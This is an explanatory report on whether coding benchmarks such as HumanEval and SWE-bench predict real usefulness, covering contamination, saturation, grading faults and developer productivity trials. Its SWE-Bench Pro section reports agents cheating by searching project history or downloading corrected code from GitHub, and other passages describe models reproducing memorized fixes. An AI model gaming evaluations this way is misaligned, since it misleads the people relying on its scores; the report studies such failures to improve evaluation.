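The subtle changes provide a fairer test because they leave the difficulty about the same. The 5.0% in the table compares scores on the changed problems with scores on all of HumanEval, but the 100 problems chosen for rewriting were easier than average. Compared with the original versions of those 100 problems, scores fell by 24.0%, which suggests that models sometimes wrote the familiar answer instead of following the changed instructions. When Xia and colleagues reworded the problems without changing the task, models tuned to follow instructions lost only 3% to 4% and base models did slightly better, so familiar wording seems to have helped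 only a little.

### Problems newer than the model

A model can't have memorized a problem that didn't exist when its training data were collected. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) therefore takes its problems from programming contests that publish new ones regularly. Each of its 511 problems is dated between May 2023 and May 2024, so an evaluator can limit the test to problems published after a model's training cut-off.

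Some models did much worse on newer problems. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of the May 2023 problems from the contest site LeetCode, but almost none from that September, the month DeepSeek's models came out. GPT-4o also did worse on LeetCode problems published after its training cut-off. The drops hardly appeared on AtCoder, another contest site. LeetCode supplied only about 18 problems a month, so the exact size of each drop is uncertain. GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude 3 models showed no sharp change.

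Jain and colleagues then compared scores on LiveCodeBench's easy problems with scores on HumanEval+, the version of HumanEval with more tests. The correlation was only 0.72, so scores on one benchmark explained about half of the variation in scores on the other. Base models and closed models, which are available only through a company's service, scored about the same on both. Many open models with extra training did well only on HumanEval+. For example, DeepSeek's smallest instruction-tuned model scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on the easy LiveCodeBench problems. Someone who used HumanEval+ to choose between an open and a closed model could therefore have chosen poorly.

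### Training towards a test's style

The base models scored similarly on the two benchmarks, which suggests that the open models' advantage on HumanEval+ came from their extra training. Jain and colleagues suspect that the exercises in that training weren't varied enough. Training on similar exercises can raise a benchmark score even if no problems leaked, just as a student can raise an exam score by practising similar questions. The student learns something real, but the score may overstate how well they know the rest of the subject.

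Matton and colleagues saw this effect when they trained a model on Evol-Instruct, a popular set of synthetic exercises. The model's score rose by 9% on HumanEval but didn't change on LBPP, a set of 161 new problems they had commissioned. Evol-Instruct contains close versions of some HumanEval problems, so contamination may account for part of the gain. The LBPP problems were also harder, so the exercises might have taught skills that help only on easy problems.

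Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating recall from practice in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They trained the open model Olmo 3 on either exact copies of half of the MBPP problems they used or new problems with the same underlying solutions, then tested it on both halves and on HumanEval.

| Training | MBPP half used in training | Other MBPP half | HumanEval |
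|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Equivalent problems | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

Exact copies mostly taught the model the answers to those problems. Equivalent problems helped it almost as much on the half it hadn't practised, and more on HumanEval. Each score has a standard error of three to four points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The gain on HumanEval suggests that practising short Python problems helps with other short Python problems, but it doesn't show any benefit for work in a large project.

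Developers may unintentionally provide this kind of practice. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one equivalent of every MBPP problem in Olmo 3's training data, and a combination of standard filters would have removed only 0.57% of the matching pairs. Using HumanEval scores to choose which version of a model to release can have a similar effect, because it favours versions that happen to suit the test.

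### Saturation

HumanEval is also saturated, meaning leading models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. The table shows its scores from Codex in 2021 to the last results in OpenAI's comparison. The figures for 2022 to 2024 come from the timeline in CodeSOTA's *SATURATED*.

| Date | Model | HumanEval score |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Codex | 28.8% |
| 2022 | code-davinci-002 | 47% |
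| March 2023 | ChatGPT | 72% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 | 85.7% |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 90.2% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.7% |
| 2025 | o3-mini, high setting | 97.6% |
| 2025 | o4-mini, high setting | 99.3% |

The o3-mini score appears in a copy of OpenAI's comparison on Ecosyste.ms, and the o4-mini score appears in a summary called *OpenAI Simple Evals*. OpenAI announced on the comparison's original page, *simple-evals*, that it would stop adding new models in July 2025. Smaller developers still use the benchmark. For example, the Indian company Sarvam published a score of 92.1% for its 30-billion-parameter model, according to LLM Reference.

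In OpenAI's last HumanEval results, the larger o3 model scored 88.4% at its high setting, about nine points below o3-mini, although it did better on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but o3 is unlikely to have been worse at writing ten-line functions. Its score may instead reflect something incidental, such as how it formatted its answers.

SWE-bench Verified later became contaminated as well, and OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives this as a reason for abandoning the benchmark.

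### What a small gap means

Even without contamination, a test with 164 problems can't measure small differences reliably. If the problems were a random sample from a large collection, and a model could solve a share p of that collection, its score on n problems would fall within the following margin of p about 95% of the time:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.9 and n = 164, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.09/164), or about 4.6 percentage points. A model with a true success rate of 90% could score from about 85% to 95%. That range covers the scores of GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the table.

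Comparing two models on the same problems is somewhat more precise, because both face the same easy and hard ones. Suppose model A solves 150 problems and model B solves 146, for scores of 91.5% and 89.0%. Both solve 142 and both fail 10. Of the remaining 12, A solves eight and B solves the other four. If the models were equally good, each of those 12 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 39% of the time.

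A little contamination also matters more when scores are near the maximum. Two models that would each fail eight HumanEval problems would both score 95.1%. If one of them has memorized the answers to four of those eight, it scores 97.6% and appears to have halved its error rate. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) similarly argues that most of the useful information in a saturated benchmark comes from the few problems that are still difficult and haven't leaked.

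### The case that high scores are mostly real

Memorization is a poor explanation for the overall rise in HumanEval scores since 2021, though it can explain a particular model's score. Hy3-preview still scored 82.6% when Qin and colleagues counted as failures all the problems it had reproduced. Their test could have missed some memorized problems, but models also do well on new ones. In 2024, GPT-4o solved 63% of LBPP and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64%. For LBPP, Matton and colleagues had asked for original problems that a strong model couldn't solve, so it should have been considerably harder than HumanEval.

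Models have improved a great deal since then. Qin and colleagues ran Kimi K3.1 Pro on 89 tasks from DeepSWE, the set of longer tasks from real projects, and on versions with changed requirements or starting code. It solved 83.8% of the originals and 68.0% of the changed versions. The drop suggests that familiarity with the originals helped, although some of the changes may have made the tasks harder. But a model that solves two-thirds of the changed versions doesn't need memorised answers to write a ten-line function.

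Memorization may also matter less for easy tasks. *BenchChecker* (2026) estimated how much contamination raised the scores of the ten best systems on Multi-SWE-bench, a set of bug fixes in several programming languages. Correcting for contamination lowered their success rates by about 20% on easy bugs and 40% on medium ones. HumanEval problems are easier than most of these bugs.

Spiesberger and colleagues themselves warn against treating benchmark gains as illusory, and acknowledge that a model may be useful even if it has only learned to handle tasks close to its training data. This limitation matters little to someone who wants a routine function, but more to someone whose codebase is unlike anything in that data.

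## Whether scores predict usefulness to programmers

A model may solve HumanEval problems without having memorized any answers and still be little help to a programmer. Using scores to predict usefulness also assumes that ability on the benchmark carries over to the job, and checking this requires measuring something outside the benchmark. Researchers have mostly measured how long programmers take to complete tasks with a model's help, or which model's code they prefer.

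### Time saved with better models

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 people 35 minutes to solve as many short Python tasks as they could. A control group of 39 worked without AI. Everyone else had one of seven models, which either suggested code as the participant typed or answered questions in a chat window. The models could not see the task descriptions, so participants had to explain what they wanted. Eight of the 17 tasks came from HumanEval. Most of the others involved completing or changing existing code, or rearranging tables of data.

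People without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task. The table shows how that changed with each type of model, combining the typing and chat versions. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the model had no effect.

| Model | Change in time per task | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds slower | – |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds faster | 0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds faster | 0.04 |
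| GPT-4o | 60 seconds faster | 0.10 |

CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 have higher benchmark scores than CodeLlama-7b and saved programmers more time. But only GPT-3.5's time saving was statistically significant, and no model significantly increased the number of tasks programmers finished.

Programmers' time savings did not grow in proportion to the models' scores. The chat version of CodeLlama-34b scores 19% higher on HumanEval than CodeLlama-7b (a relative increase, as from 50% to 59.5%), and people using it were 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scores 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but people using it were only another 8.3% faster. Speed did not differ significantly between people using GPT-4o and people using GPT-3.5.

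These estimates are imprecise because each model had only about 25 to 35 users. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8% to 38.7% for the first gain, and from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster for the second. True gains of 5% and 22% would fit these intervals and would be almost exactly proportional to the differences in score. Still, the savings should probably level off at some point. If a programmer spends half of a 400-second task reading the description and checking the result, even a model that writes perfect code can save at most 200 seconds.

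In Mozannar and colleagues' study, AI helped least on the tasks most like HumanEval. People with AI were 26.3% faster on the data tasks and 17.1% faster at editing code, but 11.4% slower on the algorithmic problems, nearly all of which came from HumanEval. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included some problems that GPT-3.5 could not solve. Explaining a ten-line function to a model can also take nearly as long as writing it.

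The study supports a modest version of the ranking claim, that a model with a much better score is likely to save more time on short tasks. It provides little evidence about larger projects. About 80% of the participants were students, and none of the tasks should have taken an experienced programmer more than 20 minutes.

### Which code programmers prefer

Mozannar and colleagues also found that how often people accepted a model's suggestions did not match how much time it saved them. People accepted only 5% of CodeLlama-34b's suggestions, compared with 9% of CodeLlama-7b's, although only the larger of the two saved them time. They also rated the larger model less helpful. Many complained that its suggestions ignored the code they had already written, and its chat version took about twice as long to reply as the other models did.

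*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected preferences from people doing their own work. Its free extension for the VS Code editor shows two models' suggestions for the same piece of code and counts the one the user accepts as the winner. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models. The code was far more varied than HumanEval's, covering 103 programming languages, and only 18% of it involved designing algorithms. The median suggestion came with about 1,600 characters of surrounding code, four times the length of a typical HumanEval prompt.

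Chi and colleagues compared their ranking with five others using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlations with three automatically graded benchmarks were 0.10 for LiveBench, −0.15 for LiveCodeBench and −0.10 for BigCodeBench. The correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers in a chat window, was 0.48 overall and 0.62 for coding questions. The comparison did not include HumanEval, but BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench, like HumanEval, consist of self-contained problems.

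It would be easy to conclude that benchmark scores are useless for predicting what programmers prefer. But ten models are too few to show this. A standard method for finding the range of plausible correlations first converts the observed correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

and then adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. For r = 0.10 and n = 10, z is 0.100 and the margin is 1.96/√7, or 0.741, which gives a range from −0.641 to 0.841. Converting these limits back to correlations gives about −0.57 to 0.69. The data are therefore compatible with a fairly strong positive relationship, and with a fairly strong negative one.

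The same calculation for the 0.62 correlation with chat votes gives a range from about −0.02 to 0.90. The two ranges overlap so much that the study doesn't show that chat votes predict preferences better than benchmarks do. Some of the comparisons included only eight or nine of the ten models, so the true ranges are even wider.

The models were also too similar for a clear test. Chi and colleagues found that five of the ten were about equally strong, so the order of those five was partly chance. Random ordering among similar models weakens any correlation, even if the benchmark scores match the votes on which models are clearly better or worse.

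Chi and colleagues also have some evidence that the kind of task matters. They compared votes on website and server code with votes on algorithms, and the win rate changed by more than 16.6 percentage points for 31% of model pairs. It changed that much for only 7% of pairs between Python and other languages. Smaller models such as GPT-4o mini and Qwen-2.5-Coder tended to rank higher on the benchmarks than in the votes. Chi and colleagues suggest that these models may have been trained too much on contest-style problems.

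### Why the two studies disagree

Mozannar and colleagues found that programmers tended to work faster with models that had higher benchmark scores, while Chi and colleagues found almost no relationship between models' scores and users' votes. These findings can both be right because speed and preference are different outcomes. A programmer might prefer a short suggestion that is easy to read, then spend ten minutes fixing a bug in it. In Copilot Arena, the median user voted seven seconds after the suggestions appeared, which is rarely enough time to find out whether the code works.

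In *BIGCODEARENA*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this problem by letting people run both programs before voting. They cite earlier research showing that people often misjudge whether code is correct if they haven't run it. For example, two photo gallery programs may look equally good as text, but only one may produce a working page. Votes cast after running the programs are probably a better guide to whether code works, but they still don't measure time saved.

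How well a benchmark predicts usefulness also depends on which models are compared. CodeLlama-7b and GPT-3.5 are so far apart in ability that almost any reasonable test would rank them correctly. Copilot Arena compared models that were all among the best of their time, and a benchmark that ranks the first two correctly could easily misrank those.

### Experienced developers in their own projects

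Neither study measured whether AI speeds up professionals on larger pieces of work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this in a randomized trial at METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a function that split "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" into several sentences at its exclamation marks. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

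Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, the developers had predicted that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%.

The developers mainly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 93.7% on HumanEval, but using AI did not save these developers time. The trial compared work done with AI to work done without it, not one model with another, so it doesn't test whether HumanEval ranks models correctly.

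Becker and colleagues looked for explanations of the slowdown in screen recordings, interviews and surveys. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well. They also reported that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects. Self-contained problems don't require such knowledge.

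The slowdown may affect only developers who know a large project very well. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large time savings in small new projects or unfamiliar code. They also cite an earlier experiment in which developers with AI help built a basic web server 56% faster. That task came with tests the developers could see, and the models' training data probably included many similar programs. AI can therefore save a lot of time on tasks that resemble benchmark problems without saving any on tasks in a mature project.

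### The follow-up experiment

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

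METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Holding back tasks from an experiment can hide a large benefit. Suppose AI halves the time for four of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other six. AI then saves 20% of the total time. But if the developer submits only the other six tasks, the experiment will show no saving.

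*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the experiment's data and estimated a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected to finish much faster with AI. If developers can partly predict where AI will help, it would probably have saved more time on the tasks they held back from the experiment than on the ones they submitted.

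METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some people from taking part. Some participants ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, and had trouble saying how long any one task had taken. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but can't say by how much.

Asking people directly avoids these problems but creates others. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, ranging from 1.4 to 2 times. The difference makes sense if people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as building an interactive display of their data. Both figures could also be too high, since the developers in the first trial overestimated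 AI's effect by about 40 percentage points.

### Why most benchmarks rise together

HumanEval could still rank models correctly if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Desai and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks suggested that they do. It did not cover coding, but an earlier study did.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) examined 77 base models on benchmarks that included HumanEval and tests of knowledge, mathematics and common sense. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. That combination was close to an average of all the tests and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation.

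Ruan and colleagues then tried to predict how well models would do as agents on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of multi-step tasks. They fitted a formula to weaker models and used it to predict the scores of stronger ones, including GPT-4. The predictions were accurate, and HumanEval had one of the largest weights in the formula. This is good evidence that a short coding test can help predict performance on quite different tasks. But the formula predicted scores on other benchmarks, not usefulness at work, and only a few strong models were available to check it.

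Epoch AI finds a similar pattern in more recent data, with a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. It warns that correlations tend to be higher when the models come from a wide range of years, because almost any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019.

A high correlation can therefore hide complete disagreement about similar models. Suppose two tests each rank six models, two from 2021, two from 2023 and two from 2025. Both tests put the newer models above the older ones, but they disagree about which model is better within every pair:

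| Model | Rank on test 1 | Rank on test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first model | 1 | 2 |
| 2025, second model | 2 | 1 |
| 2023, first model | 3 | 4 |
| 2023, second model | 4 | 3 |
| 2021, first model | 5 | 6 |
| 2021, second model | 6 | 5 |

The rank correlation between the two tests is 0.83, but they rank the two newest models in opposite order. This disagreement matters because people choosing a coding assistant usually compare models of about the same age.

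HumanEval was probably a reasonable guide to general coding ability in 2021, when models' scores were far apart, but it is now too saturated to be one. Training towards the test also makes scores a weaker guide to ability, as with the open models that did well on HumanEval+ but poorly on LiveCodeBench's easy problems.

It is also unclear why scores on different benchmarks rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* considers whether models have a single underlying ability that improves everything at once, or many separate abilities that companies work on at the same time. In the first case, a gain on HumanEval would suggest improvement elsewhere, but in the second, a company could raise its HumanEval score without making its model better at debugging or design.

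Benchmark scores alone can't settle this, because they would look much the same in both cases. Epoch AI found a second, weaker pattern in the data that it sees as a little evidence for separate abilities. Claude models tended to do better on agent tasks than their general level would predict, and worse on vision and advanced mathematics. This fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents and suggests that improvement in one area doesn't automatically carry over to the rest.

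### Real development work by late 2026

Models now do a great deal of real programming, whatever HumanEval scores predict. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news brief, cites the securities filing for Anthropic's stock market listing and reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as the average for 2024.

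These figures don't mean that each engineer did 45 times as much useful work, because AI can make code longer without making it do more, as Becker and colleagues point out. Anthropic also sells Claude and knows how to use it unusually well, so other companies may get less from it. But a company could hardly run on code written mostly by a model unless the model could handle large parts of real development.

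HumanEval scores had little room left to reflect this change after 2024, but harder tests show more of it. Epoch AI and METR built MirrorCode, in which agents recreate existing programs, some of them tens of thousands of lines long, without seeing the source code. In its June progress report, METR (2026) says current agents can complete tasks of this kind that would take people weeks. The best model scored 56% as of July, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

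Even a task this large has a clear target, because the original program determines what the copy should do, but much professional work has no such target. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. A task is verifiable if its answer can be checked reliably, as with a function that must pass a set of tests. Deciding which feature customers need, or how to organize a program so others can maintain it for years, is much more open-ended.

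METR's maintainer review fits this view, since many of the AI-written changes passed the tests but weren't good enough to merge. If the gap is growing, scores on automatically graded tasks will become a worse guide to the rest of a programmer's job, however difficult the tasks are. Kapoor and colleagues also expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on changes in people and organizations than on AI's capabilities. If they're right, two companies could get very different amounts of useful work from the same model, with the same benchmark scores.

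## Whether benchmarks built from real projects do better

SWE-bench and its successors take tasks from real projects. This solves HumanEval's lack of surrounding code, because the model has to navigate a whole codebase. But these tasks can still be tiny, and they have turned out to be hard to grade fairly and easy for models to memorize.

### What SWE-bench Verified contains

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers reviewed AI-written changes for a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks. The human fixes for those tasks changed about 17 lines on average, which is only slightly longer than the average HumanEval solution. The tasks in METR's smaller 2025 comparison also came from real projects, but their human-written changes averaged over 500 lines.

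In an analysis for Epoch AI, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) compared the size of the fixes with estimates of how long each would take an experienced engineer who knew the project.

| Estimated time | Share of tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | Three tasks | – |

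The time estimates may be too low. METR had engineers fix four of the tasks in the shortest group, and the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. However, those engineers may not have known the projects.

The tasks also cover a narrow range of work. About 87% are bug fixes and only 9% are new features, whereas developers in the time-use surveys spent 9% to 14% of their time fixing bugs. Nearly half of the tasks come from the web framework Django, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. The selection process explains much of this. Keeping only merged changes that included tests favours small, isolated bugs, and OpenAI's screening then removed vaguely described issues, which made the benchmark fairer but less realistic.

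Brand and Denain conclude that a near-perfect score on SWE-bench Verified would be strong evidence that a model can fix small to medium issues in Python projects on its own. That is a much narrower ability than developing software. According to METR, the best models of early 2025 could resolve 40% to 52% of the benchmark's issues, yet the experienced developers in its trial took longer when they used AI.

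### Tests that reject correct solutions

HumanEval's weak tests mainly cause false passes. In SWE-bench Verified, false fails are also a serious problem, though Brand and Denain thought they were fairly rare. They found 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems could solve, checked 40 by hand and judged 14 invalid. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 would be invalid, which is 6% of the benchmark. Applying the rate to tasks that only one or two of the systems had solved raised the figure to 10%. They therefore put the error rate at 5% to 10%.

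A later audit, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. It found that 82 of them (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, so it doesn't mean that most of SWE-bench Verified is faulty. But even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16.4% of the benchmark, well above Brand and Denain's estimate. Having more reviewers probably helped OpenAI find faults that two people had missed, but it may also have led OpenAI to count some debatable cases.

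In 49 of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One such task comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. A user asked for pyreverse, pylint's program for drawing diagrams of a project's classes, to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who made the change wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests start by importing it:

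```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The name `get_annotation` does not appear in the user's request. If a model puts the same logic in a function called `read_hint`, the diagrams are correct, but Python stops with an import error before running any test in the file.

In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. For example, one pull request to SymPy fixed three faults in `nthroot_mod`, a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, but the task description covers only one of them. Models often fixed that fault and then failed the tests for the other two.

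METR's maintainers found hardly any false fails, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model had failed repeatedly, while METR looked at individual failures by five models, some weaker than o3. An unfair test makes no difference when the code is wrong anyway, and weaker models write wrong code more often.

### Recalling the original fixes

Passing an unfair test can be a sign of contamination, because a model trained on the original fix may reproduce the missing details. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django might have added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

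OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had memorized about every task in SWE-bench Verified. For each task, GPT-5 was given the original fix and had 15 turns to prompt each model. Another model checked the strongest cases to ensure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

All three models recalled some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one issue when given part of a sentence from it. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that another fix had changed and quoted a code comment verbatim. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of an issue and its fix from the task's ID alone. OpenAI didn't report how many tasks each model could recall, so these examples don't show how much contamination raised the scores.

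Later scores are hard to explain by coding ability alone. R&D World (2026) lists a score of 95.0% for Anthropic's Fable 5, so it failed 25 of the 500 tasks. Even if all 25 were among the 82 faulty ones, Fable 5 still passed 57 tasks that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible. It may have memorized the fixes or inferred the missing details from each project's conventions, or some of the tasks may have been fairer than OpenAI thought.

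### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which it had found to be less contaminated. Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluation services to AI developers, built SWE-Bench Pro. The benchmark's public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript.

OpenAI withdrew the recommendation five months later. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher reviewed these and judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this review put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. The true share could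 be higher, since the remaining 445 tasks didn't get the same close review.

Some of the broken tasks were too easy because their tests barely checked the requested feature. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents considered it the main fault in 4.1%. By either count, about a quarter of the tasks were unfairly hard, for example because of a misleading description. A model that solved every task except these would score about 75%, so the model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of them.

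Much of the rise in scores must still reflect real improvement or recall on sound tasks. By the engineers' count, broken tasks could explain at most 34 of the 57 points, even if a model had failed all of them at the start and passed all of them eight months later.

The choice of agent software can also change which model appears better. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, ran models with the same simple terminal tool. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 50.5%. The models' developers had reported the opposite order, with 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57.7% for GPT-5.4.

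CAIS also found that agents could cheat by searching a project's change history for the later fix or downloading the corrected code from GitHub. It hid the history and blocked the relevant sites, but warned that stronger models might find other ways to cheat. A HumanEval problem has no project history to search, so this risk comes with using a realistic environment.

### Realistic tasks and fair grading

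OpenAI attributes many of the faults to the original purpose of the issues and pull requests, which people wrote to work with one another, often through long discussions. A user reports a problem, a maintainer asks questions, and the programmer settles the details and writes tests for that particular solution. Importing `get_annotation` was reasonable in pylint's own tests because the function already existed when the project ran them, and the test became unfair only when SWE-bench used it to grade other solutions.

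A HumanEval problem is easier to grade than one from a real project because it is artificial. HumanEval describes each task for a solver who will see nothing else, and it could use tasks with one clearly correct output for each input. The tests check only the function's output, so the solver can organize the code in any way.

Benchmark designers can make a real task fairer by adding missing details to its description. In the pylint task, they could tell the model to create a function called `get_annotation`. But this makes one of the programmer's decisions for the model. The more such details they add, the more the task resembles a HumanEval problem with a large codebase attached. As the RealSWE experiment showed, models do worse when requests leave out details as real requests do.

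In *SWE-Dev*, Du, Cai and colleagues (2025) accepted this loss of realism to test larger tasks. They removed groups of related functions from real projects and asked models to rewrite them, which took an average of 190 lines across three files. GPT-4o wrote a description of each feature from the project's tests, and the team added details about the missing functions. The descriptions should therefore match the tests well, but a programmer adding a new feature doesn't usually get such a description, because nobody has written the tests yet. The best agent solved 56.44% of the harder tasks.

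Larger tasks also take more effort to prepare and run, so benchmarks tend to have fewer of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark that gives agents up to 20 hours for tasks such as rewriting Git in another programming language, but it has only 34 of them. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), which is separate from RealSWE, avoids public code by licensing private codebases from companies. The best system resolved 38.8% of the tasks, but there are only ten, far too few to estimate how well a model would do on company code in general.

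### Grading whether a change could be merged

Another approach keeps the request short and makes the grading more flexible. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped create its 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, but the model also gets the project's rules on testing and style.

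For each task, the maintainer lists the requirements for merging a change. A solution scores zero if it fails any "blocker", a requirement the maintainer would not merge the change without. Otherwise, its score depends on the weights of the requirements it meets, including less important ones such as readability.

Some of the checks are ordinary unit tests, but a language model can adapt them to the solution being graded. This could prevent false fails like the one in the pylint task, because the model could change the imported name from `get_annotation` to `read_hint`. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail. If they pass, they don't detect the problem the agent was supposed to fix. Other checks limit how much code the agent may change, and a language model reviews the style.

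One FrontierCode task was to write a C++ helper, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning that a program prints. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. The result looks the same to the user, but if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of these warnings would go there. Tests of the program's current output wouldn't reveal this fault, but FrontierCode counts it as a blocker.

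Other maintainers might have merged that change and fixed it later. Maintainers sometimes reject good human code, as METR's review showed, and good code would probably sometimes fail one maintainer's written requirements too. Cognition says FrontierCode misclassifies solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro. Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination, but this also makes the claim hard for outsiders to check.

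Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks than version 1.1. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines and 67% more files on average. The new version also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one part of the code, the model may need to find and fix the same bug elsewhere. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, often because reviewers found faults in the original.

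The table shows Cognition's results for the eight models it listed on both versions.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
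| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The models' scores were within 11 points of one another on the older version but spread over 28 points on the newer one. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Grok 4.7 grew from about 6 points to 14. A small gap on one benchmark can therefore become a large one on harder tasks, even when both benchmarks use real projects and similar grading.

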